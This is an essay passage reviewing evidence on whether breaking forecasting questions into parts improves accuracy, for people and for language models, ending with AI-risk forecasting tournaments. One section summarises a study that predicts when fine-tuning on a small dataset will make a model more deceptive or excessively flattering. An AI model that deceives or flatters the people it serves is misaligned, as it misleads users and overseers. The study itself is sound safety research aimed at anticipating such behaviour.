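People estimated TV Guide's circulation less accurately when they broke the question down, even though the circulation is large, because they were no better at estimating the parts than the whole. In the question about Argentine immigrants, one of the parts was the population of the United States, and the median guess was off by a factor of nearly two. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that people should break a question down only if the answer is both large and uncertain and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. They suggest trying the question on about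 20 people first, and considering a breakdown if the top quarter of answers averages seven digits or more.

Whether breaking a question down helps may depend more on which way it moves the estimates than on how many digits the answer has. The number of digits can't matter in itself, since anyone can add digits to a distance by measuring it in inches. Judging by the paper's quartiles, the breakdown raised the typical estimate on at least eight of the ten questions. Most direct estimates were too low. For car accidents, three-quarters of people said about 1.5 million or less when the true number was 24 million, so raising the estimates made them far more accurate. For Argentine immigrants, the direct estimates were already too high, and raising them made the answers much worse.

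A possible cause is that breakdowns often require people to estimate small percentages. People whose answers are biased towards giving each option an equal share, as in partition dependence, might say 5% when the right figure is 0.5%, which makes the product ten times too high.

Breaking questions down seems to have removed a lot of shared bias, as well as reducing the scatter in people's answers. MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed a 1988 experiment by averaging each group's estimates, which cancels much of the scatter between people and leaves mostly the error they share. For six large and uncertain quantities, the direct averages were typically off by a factor of 99, and the averages from the breakdowns by a factor of 3. For five better-known quantities, the direct averages were slightly closer to the truth, typically off by a factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3.

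### Ranges

A rough estimate is more useful if the person giving it knows how rough it is. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people how likely their estimates were to be within 10% of the true value. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their estimates to be that close, but only 10.9% were. People who broke the questions down expected 32.6% to be that close, but only 9.0% were.

Overconfidence fell from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points, which counts as better calibration. But it fell only because people became less confident; slightly fewer of their estimates were within 10% of the truth. People may have realized how little they knew when they had to guess several unfamiliar numbers.

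Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, tested ranges more directly. They asked people for five points on a probability distribution for each of several almanac quantities. These included a low value that the truth had only a 1% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had only a 1% chance of exceeding. One group judged each quantity directly, a second judged parts that the experimenters had chosen, and a third chose the parts and how to combine them.

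Neither kind of breakdown significantly improved the accuracy of people's middle estimates or the calibration of their distributions, and who chose the parts made no significant difference. But the breakdowns reversed the direction of the bias. Direct estimates tended to be too low, with the truth often above the high value, while estimates from the breakdowns tended to be too high, with the truth often below the low value.

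Suppose the true answer to a question is 10 million. Someone who answers directly might give a range of 1 million to 9 million and a middle estimate of 3 million. After breaking the question down, the same person might give a range of 12 million to 100 million and a middle estimate of 35 million. Both middle estimates are off by a factor of about 3.5, and neither range contains the true answer.

In a similar study published the same year, Hora, Dodd and Hora found that breaking questions down made people's ranges much better calibrated. The sizes of the quantities may explain why the results conflict. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, people in Hora's study estimated three quantities more accurately after a breakdown, each with at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. People tend to badly underestimate quantities like these, so a breakdown that raises their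 estimates will bring both the estimate and the range closer to the truth. If Henrion's almanac quantities included many that people underestimated only slightly, the same rise would have made those estimates too high. This would explain the reversed bias, but confirming it would require varying the size of the quantities while keeping everything else the same.

Chance could also affect a result that depends on only a few quantities. If 50 people each give ranges for three quantities, there are 150 ranges but only three true values. One unusually large value can fall outside most people's ranges for that quantity.

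MacGregor and Armstrong report two details that make Henrion's result harder to dismiss. Henrion and his colleagues told participants the population of the United States, so bad guesses about it can't have spoiled the breakdowns. Participants also said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so apparently a breakdown can fail to help even when its parts feel easier.

There is a mathematical reason not to expect too much from breakdowns here. Suppose someone multiplies n estimates, and their real errors are typically k times as large as their ranges imply. If they combine the ranges as though the errors were independent, but any two errors have a correlation of r, then on a logarithmic scale

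$$\frac{\text{real spread of errors}}{\text{spread the combined range implies}} = k\sqrt{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If the errors really are independent, the combined range is too narrow by the same factor as the ranges for the parts. If the person is overconfident by a factor of 2 about each of four parts, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined range is too narrow by a factor of 3.2. Breaking the question down improves calibration only if people are sufficiently less overconfident about the parts than about the whole.

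### Probabilities of events

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, report the most encouraging result for probabilities. In two experiments, they asked graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions. The students estimated some probabilities directly. For others, they considered a related event and judged how likely the answer was with and without it. For example, someone judging whether one river is longer than another might first consider whether the first one crosses a national border. The researchers then combined these judgements using the law of total probability.

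The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones on a squared-error score similar to the Brier score. They also changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again. Kleinmuntz and his colleagues think the method works partly because random errors in the separate judgements cancel out, and partly because it makes the final probabilities less extreme.

The combined figure is less extreme because it is a weighted average. A student who would say 95% if asked directly might give 98% if the river crosses a border and 70% if it doesn't. If the student puts the chance of a border at 70%, the combined probability is about 90%. This helps people who are too sure of their answers, but it could make estimates worse when the correct probability is extreme, such as 0.1%.

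An earlier study of real forecasts found no such benefit. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, asked 36 people to forecast events such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. They gave probabilities for single events and combinations of events. They also gave conditional probabilities, which the researchers used to calculate the probabilities of the combinations.

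The calculated probabilities were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. People also did about as well on combinations as on single events, which casts doubt on the idea that simple probabilities are easier to judge. The answer format made a clearer difference. Of the 36 people, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

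These two studies don't contradict each other. Kleinmuntz and his colleagues combined estimates by averaging over conditions, while some of the combinations in the 1988 study required multiplying probabilities. General knowledge questions may also differ from forecasts, and the 1988 study had only 36 people, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

A breakdown makes probabilities more coherent, because the arithmetic guarantees it, but probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009), Wright, Bolger and Rowe found little evidence that coherence improves calibration. In the 1988 study and another in 1994, people with more coherent probabilities were not better calibrated.

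They suggest letting people break down a question in their own way, because the experimenter's breakdown may not match how they think. The experiments on quantities give this idea little support. Henrion and his colleagues found no difference between people's own breakdowns and the experimenters'. In a small trial by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who wrote their own breakdown did slightly worse than 11 who were given one, though the difference could have been due to chance.

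Wright and colleagues also say that when an event is too far in the future for anyone to check the forecasts, the only strategy is to make sure people's judgements are coherent. This is worth doing, since incoherent probabilities can't all be right, but by their own account, coherence gives little reason to expect better calibration.

### Random error and shared bias

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer developed a theory of when breaking down a probability makes the estimate more consistent, in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (working paper 1986, journal article 1988). In the article, they treat random error in the final estimate as a function of the characteristics of the separate judgements.

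One can derive the basic result for a single condition, B. Let q be the probability of B, and let a and b be the probabilities of the event with and without B. By the law of total probability, the combined estimate is

$$p = qa + (1-q)b$$

Suppose each of the three judgements has an independent random error, with standard deviations σ_q, σ_a and σ_b. The variance of the combined estimate is then

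$$\sigma_p^2 = q^2\sigma_a^2 + (1-q)^2\sigma_b^2 + (a-b)^2\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_q^2(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2)$$

The first two terms come from averaging the conditional probabilities. Because q and 1 − q are both less than 1, squaring them makes the errors smaller. The third term comes from doubt about B and is larger when B strongly affects the probability of the event. The last term is usually small.

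Suppose every judgement has a random error of 10 percentage points, including a direct judgement of the event:

| Probability of B | Event if B | Event if not B | Random error in the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 7.2 points |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | 8.2 points |
| 90% | 70% | 30% | 10.0 points |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 10.8 points |

The method reduces noise most when B makes no difference to the event, but nobody would normally choose such a condition. In the last row, B almost determines whether the event happens, so the forecaster has mostly replaced a hard judgement about the event with an equally hard one about B. Choosing that condition makes sense only if the forecaster knows more about B than about the event.

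The table also suggests a tougher comparison, with the average of three direct answers instead of a single one. If their errors were independent, that average would have an error of only 5.8 points, lower than in any row of the table. In practice people remember their earlier answers, so the errors wouldn't be independent. Asking about different conditions may be a good way to avoid this. But an experiment that compares three judgements with one can't separate the benefit of the breakdown from the benefit of the extra judgements.

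Using more conditions could reduce the noise further. If a forecaster knew that four conditions were equally likely, averaging four conditional estimates would reduce a 10-point error to 5 points. But the forecaster usually has to estimate the conditions' probabilities too, and may know little about some of them. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how many conditions to use, and Andradóttir and Bier (1998) model the precision of the resulting estimates.

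As with the forecaster who was pessimistic by temperament, averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every judgement, and can even enlarge it. In the second row of the table, the right answer is 50%. If all three judgements are 10 points too high, the forecaster gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%, or 64%.

Chains of premises behave differently because their probabilities are multiplied. Six premises at 61% each give a product of 5.2%. If each estimate has an independent random error of 10 points, the product is typically off by about 2 points. That is about 40% of its value, compared with 16% for each premise. An experiment showing that averaging over conditions helps is therefore weak evidence that multiplying premises does.

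### One hour of training

The Good Judgment Project ran the largest experiments on improving people's forecasts. This research team won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015, its volunteers forecast, for example, whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to training that took less than an hour.

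Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that training improved Brier scores in all four years. Their summary puts the improvement at 6% to 11%, but their results show 12% in the second year. In the first year, the average score was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with it. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions these scores equal 0.21 and 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale.

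Forecasters learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average independent estimates, to use statistical models, and to watch for common biases. In the first year, a second group learned to question their assumptions, imagine best and worst cases, and keep their probabilities consistent, and did about as well as the first group. Some of this resembles breaking a question down, but none of the principles involves splitting a question into parts and recombining them by a rule.

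In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which principles they had used. They made their most accurate forecasts when they said they had compared the event with similar ones. But they chose when to use each principle, so the result doesn't show how much that principle helped. Chang and colleagues didn't test the parts of the training separately, but say future research should.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) is a later analysis of why the training worked in the same tournaments. It separates a forecaster's tendency to go too high or too low (bias) from how much relevant evidence their forecasts reflect (information) and from variation unrelated to what happens (noise). For example, a forecaster predicting whether a fair coin will land heads twice in a row should say 50% after learning that the first toss was heads and 0% after learning that it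 was tails. This variation reflects information. If they mistakenly respond the same way to a toss of some other coin, their forecasts vary just as much, but all the variation is noise.

For forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known, the model gives these estimates for people working alone:

| | Untrained | Trained | Resulting improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.8% |
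| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0% |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 6.2% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from less noise. People still overestimated the chance that things would change by almost as much as before, even though the training was supposed to correct biases. Among people who worked in teams, training similarly improved the score by 10% through less noise and by about 2% through less bias and more information.

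In this analysis, "noise" can include lasting differences between forecasters as well as one person's changes of mind, because the model gives each group a single figure for it. Satopää and colleagues also can't completely rule out that this figure includes some systematic errors that the model didn't account for. They tested the model on simulated data and other experiments, which makes such errors less likely to explain the whole result.

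The tournaments show that a package of advice can reduce noise in an hour, but they can't show how much breaking a question down contributes. Breaking a question down also seemed to reduce noise in the experiment on general knowledge questions, but many other habits could make forecasts less noisy. For example, two people who both start from the same past frequency will probably give more similar answers than two people who start from their own impressions.

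### Multiplying the probabilities of events

Carlsmith's estimate and others like it multiply the probabilities of several events, but few experiments have tested this method directly. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post by niplav, relies on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found surprisingly little research from the previous 25 years on breaking down forecasts. Most of the positive results came from predicting the next numbers in a series, such as monthly sales.

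In one of these studies, people made better forecasts when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. In another, they did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one at a time. *Brain imaging and forecasting* describes a more recent experiment, by Petropoulos and colleagues in 2018. Some people chose a statistical model directly, while others identified the trend and seasonal pattern in a series, which determined the model to use. The second group did better overall.

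As niplav points out, this is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of events. A forecaster can see past sales trends and soon learns the next month's sales, but often has neither advantage when judging a premise. The 2006 review also includes Goodwin and Wright's warning that breaking a question down can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if people get tired of making so many judgements.

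The 1988 study by Wright, Saunders and Ayton partly fills the gap because it tested calculated probabilities for combinations of real events. It found no benefit, but it had only 36 participants, so considerable doubt remains, especially about chains of six or ten premises, where the multiple-stage fallacy is the main worry.

niplav suggests a simple experiment. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, and chance would decide whether they broke it down or used some other method. They could make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

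Thirty-five forecasts that used multiplication would probably be enough to reveal a gross error, such as an average forecast of 20% when 40% of the events happened. But they would be far too few to detect an improvement like the one from training, which reduced the average squared error by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If squared errors have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the difference between the averages of two sets of 35 forecasts has a standard error of about 0.05. Reducing that to 0.01 would take about 800 forecasts of each kind, or fewer if people used both methods on the same questions.

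A good experiment would also have to give both groups the same amount of time and include both likely and unlikely events. If the probabilities people give the premises drift towards 50%, this can bias their estimates for likely and unlikely events in opposite directions, so an experiment that reported only the average probability could miss both errors.

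## Experiments on whether breaking a question down helps language models

Making 800 forecasts by each method is a lot to ask of volunteers but easy with language models. A model can answer the same questions with and without a breakdown, and its first answer won't influence its second. Using the same questions for both methods also removes much of the effect of chance, because neither method can happen to get easier questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that differences in difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. Researchers can also give a model the same evidence each time, and repeat a question to see how much the answers vary.

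The results may not carry over to people. A model has been trained on many explanations of how to forecast, so it can imitate a careful calculation without doing one. Many recent models also work through a question in steps before they answer, even when not asked to. Their "direct" answers may already involve a breakdown, in which case an explicit one would help them less than it would help a person who would otherwise guess.

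### Changing only the instructions

The simplest experiment adds a sentence or two to the question. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 questions covered subjects such as elections, wars and share prices, and all had answers by the end of December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt just asked for a probability. The other 37 each added or changed an instruction, and these are some of the results:

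| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 13.4 points |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | 15.9 points |
| Estimate each time period separately, then combine | −0.008 | 16.2 points |
| List the sources of uncertainty | −0.005 | 14.2 points |
| Estimate the key events separately, then combine | +0.007 | 16.7 points |
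| Make a Fermi estimate (combine rough guesses of the parts) | +0.008 | 17.2 points |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 | 19.9 points |
| Write five answers and choose the best | +0.033 | 17.5 points |

Lower Brier scores are better, so the last four instructions made the forecasts worse on average. Only the last two effects were statistically significant in the main analysis. In a simpler analysis, the improvement from starting with past frequencies was also statistically significant.

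The prompt about sources of uncertainty comes closest to separating facts, models and values. Under this prompt, the model had to list data uncertainty ("What key information is missing or unclear?"), model uncertainty ("What aspects of your reasoning might be flawed?") and scenario uncertainty ("What unexpected events could change the outcome?"). Data and scenario uncertainty are both about facts, and the prompt left out values, which hardly matter when a question has clear rules for settling it. The model only had to give a final probability. The experiment therefore tested whether naming the kinds of uncertainty helps, and provides little evidence about estimating each kind and combining the results.

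The instruction to estimate key events separately is much closer to Carlsmith's method. Judging by the reported test statistics, its effect on the Brier score is plausibly between −0.004 and +0.018, so a gain of 0.02, like the one people got from training, is unlikely for these models. There was also no sign that combining event probabilities lowered the forecasts. They averaged 46.0% with this instruction and 45.3% without it, though errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

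What the breakdowns did do was make the models bolder. For a forecast p and an outcome o, coded 0 or 1,

$$(p-o)^2 = \left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2 - 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(o-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac14$$

The first term worsens the score as forecasts move away from 50%, and the second improves it when they move in the right direction. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the Bayesian prompt raised the first term by about 0.027, which is nearly all of the 0.030 by which the score got worse. With the prompt about key events, the first term rose by 0.008 and the score got worse by 0.007. In both cases the models moved further from 50% without getting any better, on balance, at choosing the direction. This is understandable, because the prompts told them to reason more but gave them no new evidence.

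A second study tested longer prompts on the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. One of the prompts, written by superforecasters, asked the model for the odds of an event, then for two or three related statements, then for the odds of the event if each statement were true. Finally it asked for overall odds. This prompt made the Brier score worse by 0.023, although in a simpler analysis the difference was 0.016 and could have been due to chance.

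The prompt resembles the method that helped Kleinmuntz's business students, but it lacks questions about how likely the related statements are and how likely the event would be if they were false, so nobody could combine the answers using the law of total probability. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while each model's average across all the prompts was 45% or less. The models may mostly have generated statements that would make the event more likely, then given too little weight to the chance that those statements were false.

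### Researching the parts

Breaking a question down may help more if the forecaster can look things up. Bosse and colleagues tested this on 500 of their 1,499 questions about current affairs. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them without being told the main question. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then received these forecasts, the research behind them and the original research on the main question, and gave a final probability. The researchers didn't use a formula to combine the parts, but told Gemini to use the sub-forecasts if it found them helpful and not to rely on them too much.

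| | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sub-questions | 0.141 | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With sub-questions | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.083 |

All of the improvement came from calibration. The typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened, measured by the square root of the calibration term, fell from about 16 percentage points to 9. Refinement got slightly worse, so the sub-questions made the probabilities more realistic without making Gemini better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

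This is the most direct evidence that sub-questions can improve calibration, but it has several weaknesses. The 95% intervals for the two Brier scores overlap a lot, at 0.122 to 0.161 without sub-questions and 0.115 to 0.149 with them. This overlap matters less because both methods answered the same questions. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

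The calibration term is also unstable in a sample of this size. On all 1,499 questions, Gemini's calibration term without sub-questions was 0.013, half its value on the sample of 500. Part of the drop from 0.026 to 0.008 may therefore be due to which questions happened to be drawn.

Simply lowering all the forecasts, without any sub-questions, might have given some of the same benefit. Every model in the study had an average forecast that was too high, between 37% and 42%, when only 29% of the events happened. An average that is eight points too high adds at least 0.006 to the calibration term by itself, and lowering the forecasts could have removed that part.

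The sub-questions also involved a lot of extra research, most of it done two days after the research on the main questions. News from those two days could have settled a few questions and changed the odds on others. Bosse and colleagues included the extra research deliberately, to see whether more effort would improve forecasts on their questions. But the result can't show whether the breakdown itself helped or whether the same amount of extra research on the main question, done on the same day, would have helped as much.

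Extra forecasts can help even when the question isn't broken down. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tests a method that uses a specially trained model to make forecasts on related questions consistent. When the researchers replaced the related questions with ten separate runs of the same question, the Brier score still fell from 0.152 to 0.138. This gain is larger than the one from sub-questions, though some of it may come from the trained model.

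Pooling forecasts from different models can also help. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined pairs of models using weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's strongest model, though with about 70 pairs per group, some may have done so by chance. In the sub-question experiment, Gemini saw GPT-5's forecasts, so it may have benefited from a second model's judgement as well as from the breakdown.

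### Combining by formula or by judgement

In newer trials, models have had to build up a forecast in explicit steps. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, had models start with a base probability, p₀, calculated where possible from a statistical model. For example, past price movements can give the chance that a share will end the month above a certain price. The language model then looked for relevant facts that the calculation left out and gave each one a multiplier, LR, for how much it should change the odds:

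$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \cdots \times LR_n$$

If the base probability is 20%, the odds are 0.25. Two facts with multipliers of 2 and 1.5 raise the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. But if both facts come from the same piece of news, only one should count, and using only the multiplier of 2 gives 33%. The instructions therefore required the model to merge or drop facts that shared a cause.

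Cao and colleagues compared this with ordinary agents that search the web, weigh the evidence in prose and state a probability. The questions came from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, and from a forecasting benchmark called FutureX, and they were settled in April and May 2026. The Brier score improved in all nine comparisons:

| Model | Polymarket | Kalshi | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
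| GPT-5.4 | 0.134 → 0.123 | 0.103 → 0.087 | 0.127 → 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.139 → 0.127 | 0.128 → 0.107 | 0.122 → 0.121 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.160 → 0.142 | 0.170 → 0.128 | 0.167 → 0.132 |

This looks like the opposite of what happened with the Bayesian prompt, which also told models to start from a prior and update it. But the newer agents had real evidence to update on, a calculated starting point and a program to do the arithmetic. The structure also changed what they searched for, leading them to sources such as official company results. Adding the multipliers improved on the base probability alone for every model and source, but the multipliers added new facts as well as a formula.

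Murphy gives a reason to doubt that the formula matters. He had models keep a structured summary of the current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, and freely revise the whole summary after each search. When he instead had models estimate how strongly the evidence favoured each outcome and calculated the update from those estimates, the forecasts were somewhat less accurate.

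The summary itself helped some models and not others. Murphy tested it on 400 questions using the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The summary raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it by 0.4 for GPT-5.4, which could be chance. Most of the gain came on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. On those questions, the typical spread between repeated forecasts of the same question fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by about as much for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose slightly for GPT-5.4.

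So the summary seems to work partly by reducing noise, as training did for the human forecasters. However, the models could also see the crowd's current probability for these questions. A summary that kept their forecasts close to that number would make them steadier and more accurate, even if its structure didn't improve the models' reasoning. Murphy doesn't know why the summary helped only the Gemini models.

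### Choosing the parts in advance

Breaking a question down before forecasting assumes that the forecaster can tell which sub-questions matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can identify those sub-questions in advance for their own forecasts. It defined a crux as a sub-question on which repeated forecasts of the same event disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion.

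In the main experiment, a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, predicted 59 college basketball games. It made nine forecasts of each game from a fixed set of scouting reports. A program compared every pair of forecasts to find the cruxes, the factual points on which they differed. Separately, the model read all the reports and named the cruxes it expected. The researchers grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both lists.

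The overlap between the cruxes the model expected and those its forecasts differed over was only 13.4%, compared with 39.2% for random draws from the same pool of cruxes. For 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for random draws. Before one game, the model expected free throws to be a crux, but its forecasts differed over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match.

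Reber and colleagues describe this as doing worse than a random shuffle. A result below the shuffled figure means that the two lists tend to be about different things. It doesn't mean the model would have done better by naming sub-questions at random, because the shuffle mixes cruxes from both lists, including those found by comparing the forecasts, which the model didn't have when it made its predictions.

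The cruxes named in advance may also be important. If every forecast assumes that an airline has enough cash, cash won't appear as a crux, even though the airline's survival depends on it and every forecast could be wrong about it. Many of the disagreements between forecasts may be trivial, and the study gave them all equal weight. The models that named the cruxes were also small. But a related test, summarised by Reber and colleagues, scores cruxes by how far their resolution moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, not far above the 0.007 from a baseline that picked the time of resolution at random.

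If this holds for larger models, a breakdown chosen beforehand will often divide a question in the wrong places. The forecaster then estimates parts on which the forecasts would have agreed anyway, and leaves the real source of variation hidden inside one of them. It might be better to make several complete forecasts first and break the question down where they differ. Even one forecast helps, since cruxes taken from a single finished forecast had an overlap of 18.8%, much closer to the random-draw figure of 25.1%. But nine forecasts of a game produced about 28 distinct cruxes, and new ones were still appearing, so three to five sub-questions could cover only a fraction of them.

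### Learning how to combine the parts

With enough past cases, a forecaster can learn from the outcomes how much weight to give each part of a question. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this to AI safety. Developers often train a finished model further on a small dataset, which can unexpectedly cause misbehaviour such as deception or excessive flattery. The task was to predict, before the training, whether a given dataset would significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour in a given model.

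The forecaster uses four numbers: how often that misbehaviour has appeared after other training runs, how consistently the dataset pushes towards it, how broadly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model already misbehaves in that way. Language models read the dataset to produce the second and third numbers. A logistic regression then combines all four, using weights fitted to 2,336 past cases. A case that is average on all four gets a probability of about 12%. If the second and third are each one standard deviation above average and the other two stay at average, the probability is about 48%.

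Chen and colleagues tested it on 426 new cases, with more capable models and new datasets. They measured how well it ranked the cases by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it didn't, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(f_{\text{yes}} > f_{\text{no}}) + \tfrac12 P(f_{\text{yes}} = f_{\text{no}})$$

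A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The trained forecaster scored 0.80, while leading general models asked only for a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to tell events from non-events, and takes no account of calibration. Dividing every forecast by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, exactly the same. The Brier score is affected by both:

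| Method | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 22% forecast for every case | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| Open model trained on outcomes, without the four numbers | 0.68 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given the four numbers, no training | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Four numbers with trained weights | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The first row uses the share of test cases that were events, about 22%. When given the four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the trained forecaster did. But its probabilities were so badly calibrated that forecasting 22% every time would have got a better Brier score. In this task, the parts provided most of the discrimination, and fitting the weights to known outcomes provided the calibration.

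The parts weren't independent of the outcomes either, because the first of the four numbers is a frequency from past training runs. Used alone, it gives an AUROC of 0.71, higher than that of any of the general models. But it is the same for every dataset, so the forecaster needs the two readings of the data to tell datasets apart. The forecaster's accuracy stopped improving much after about 1,000 past cases.

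## What forecasts of AI risk show about calibration

Chen and colleagues could fit their weights to more than 2,000 past cases, but there have been no AI catastrophes to fit weights to. Researchers have instead scored people's forecasts on shorter-term questions about AI, and asked people who disagree about the risk what would change their minds.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. The 172 questions covered the next few years as well as the rest of the century. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

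In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction due to AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, whether or not it led to extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. After four months of discussion, neither group had shifted the other's views much.

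They find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, and suggest that participants were looking for support for what they already thought. People can do this more freely with forecasts about distant dates, because nobody will check those forecasts and embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, which fits this explanation.

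Model uncertainty could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects runaway AI progress and someone who expects gradual progress may agree about the next three years and disagree completely about 2100. But a difference in models doesn't so easily explain why the strongest believers also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI did better than most participants expected. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

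| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, assigning the actual results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results probably share one cause, that AI improved faster than expected, so the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

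Experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields and AI did progress rapidly, rather than because they understood AI especially well. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, but there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50.

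Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

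The most important result for AI risk is that people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. The tournament can't rule out a modest connection, because with 169 people, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Scores based on a few dozen questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which would weaken any real correlation. Still, the result suggests that the gap between people's long-run forecasts isn't mainly about facts such as benchmark scores. A person can predict those well and still have the wrong model of what powerful AI would do.

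Some forecasts since then also look too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the progress and effects of AI.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than four-fifths of the expected increase had therefore occurred with over seven months of the year left.

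The same survey repeated a question from 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. One surprising year can justify everyone moving in the same direction, but continued rises would be better evidence of a bias about the pace of progress. Of everyone who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level.

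### What sceptics and worriers disagree about

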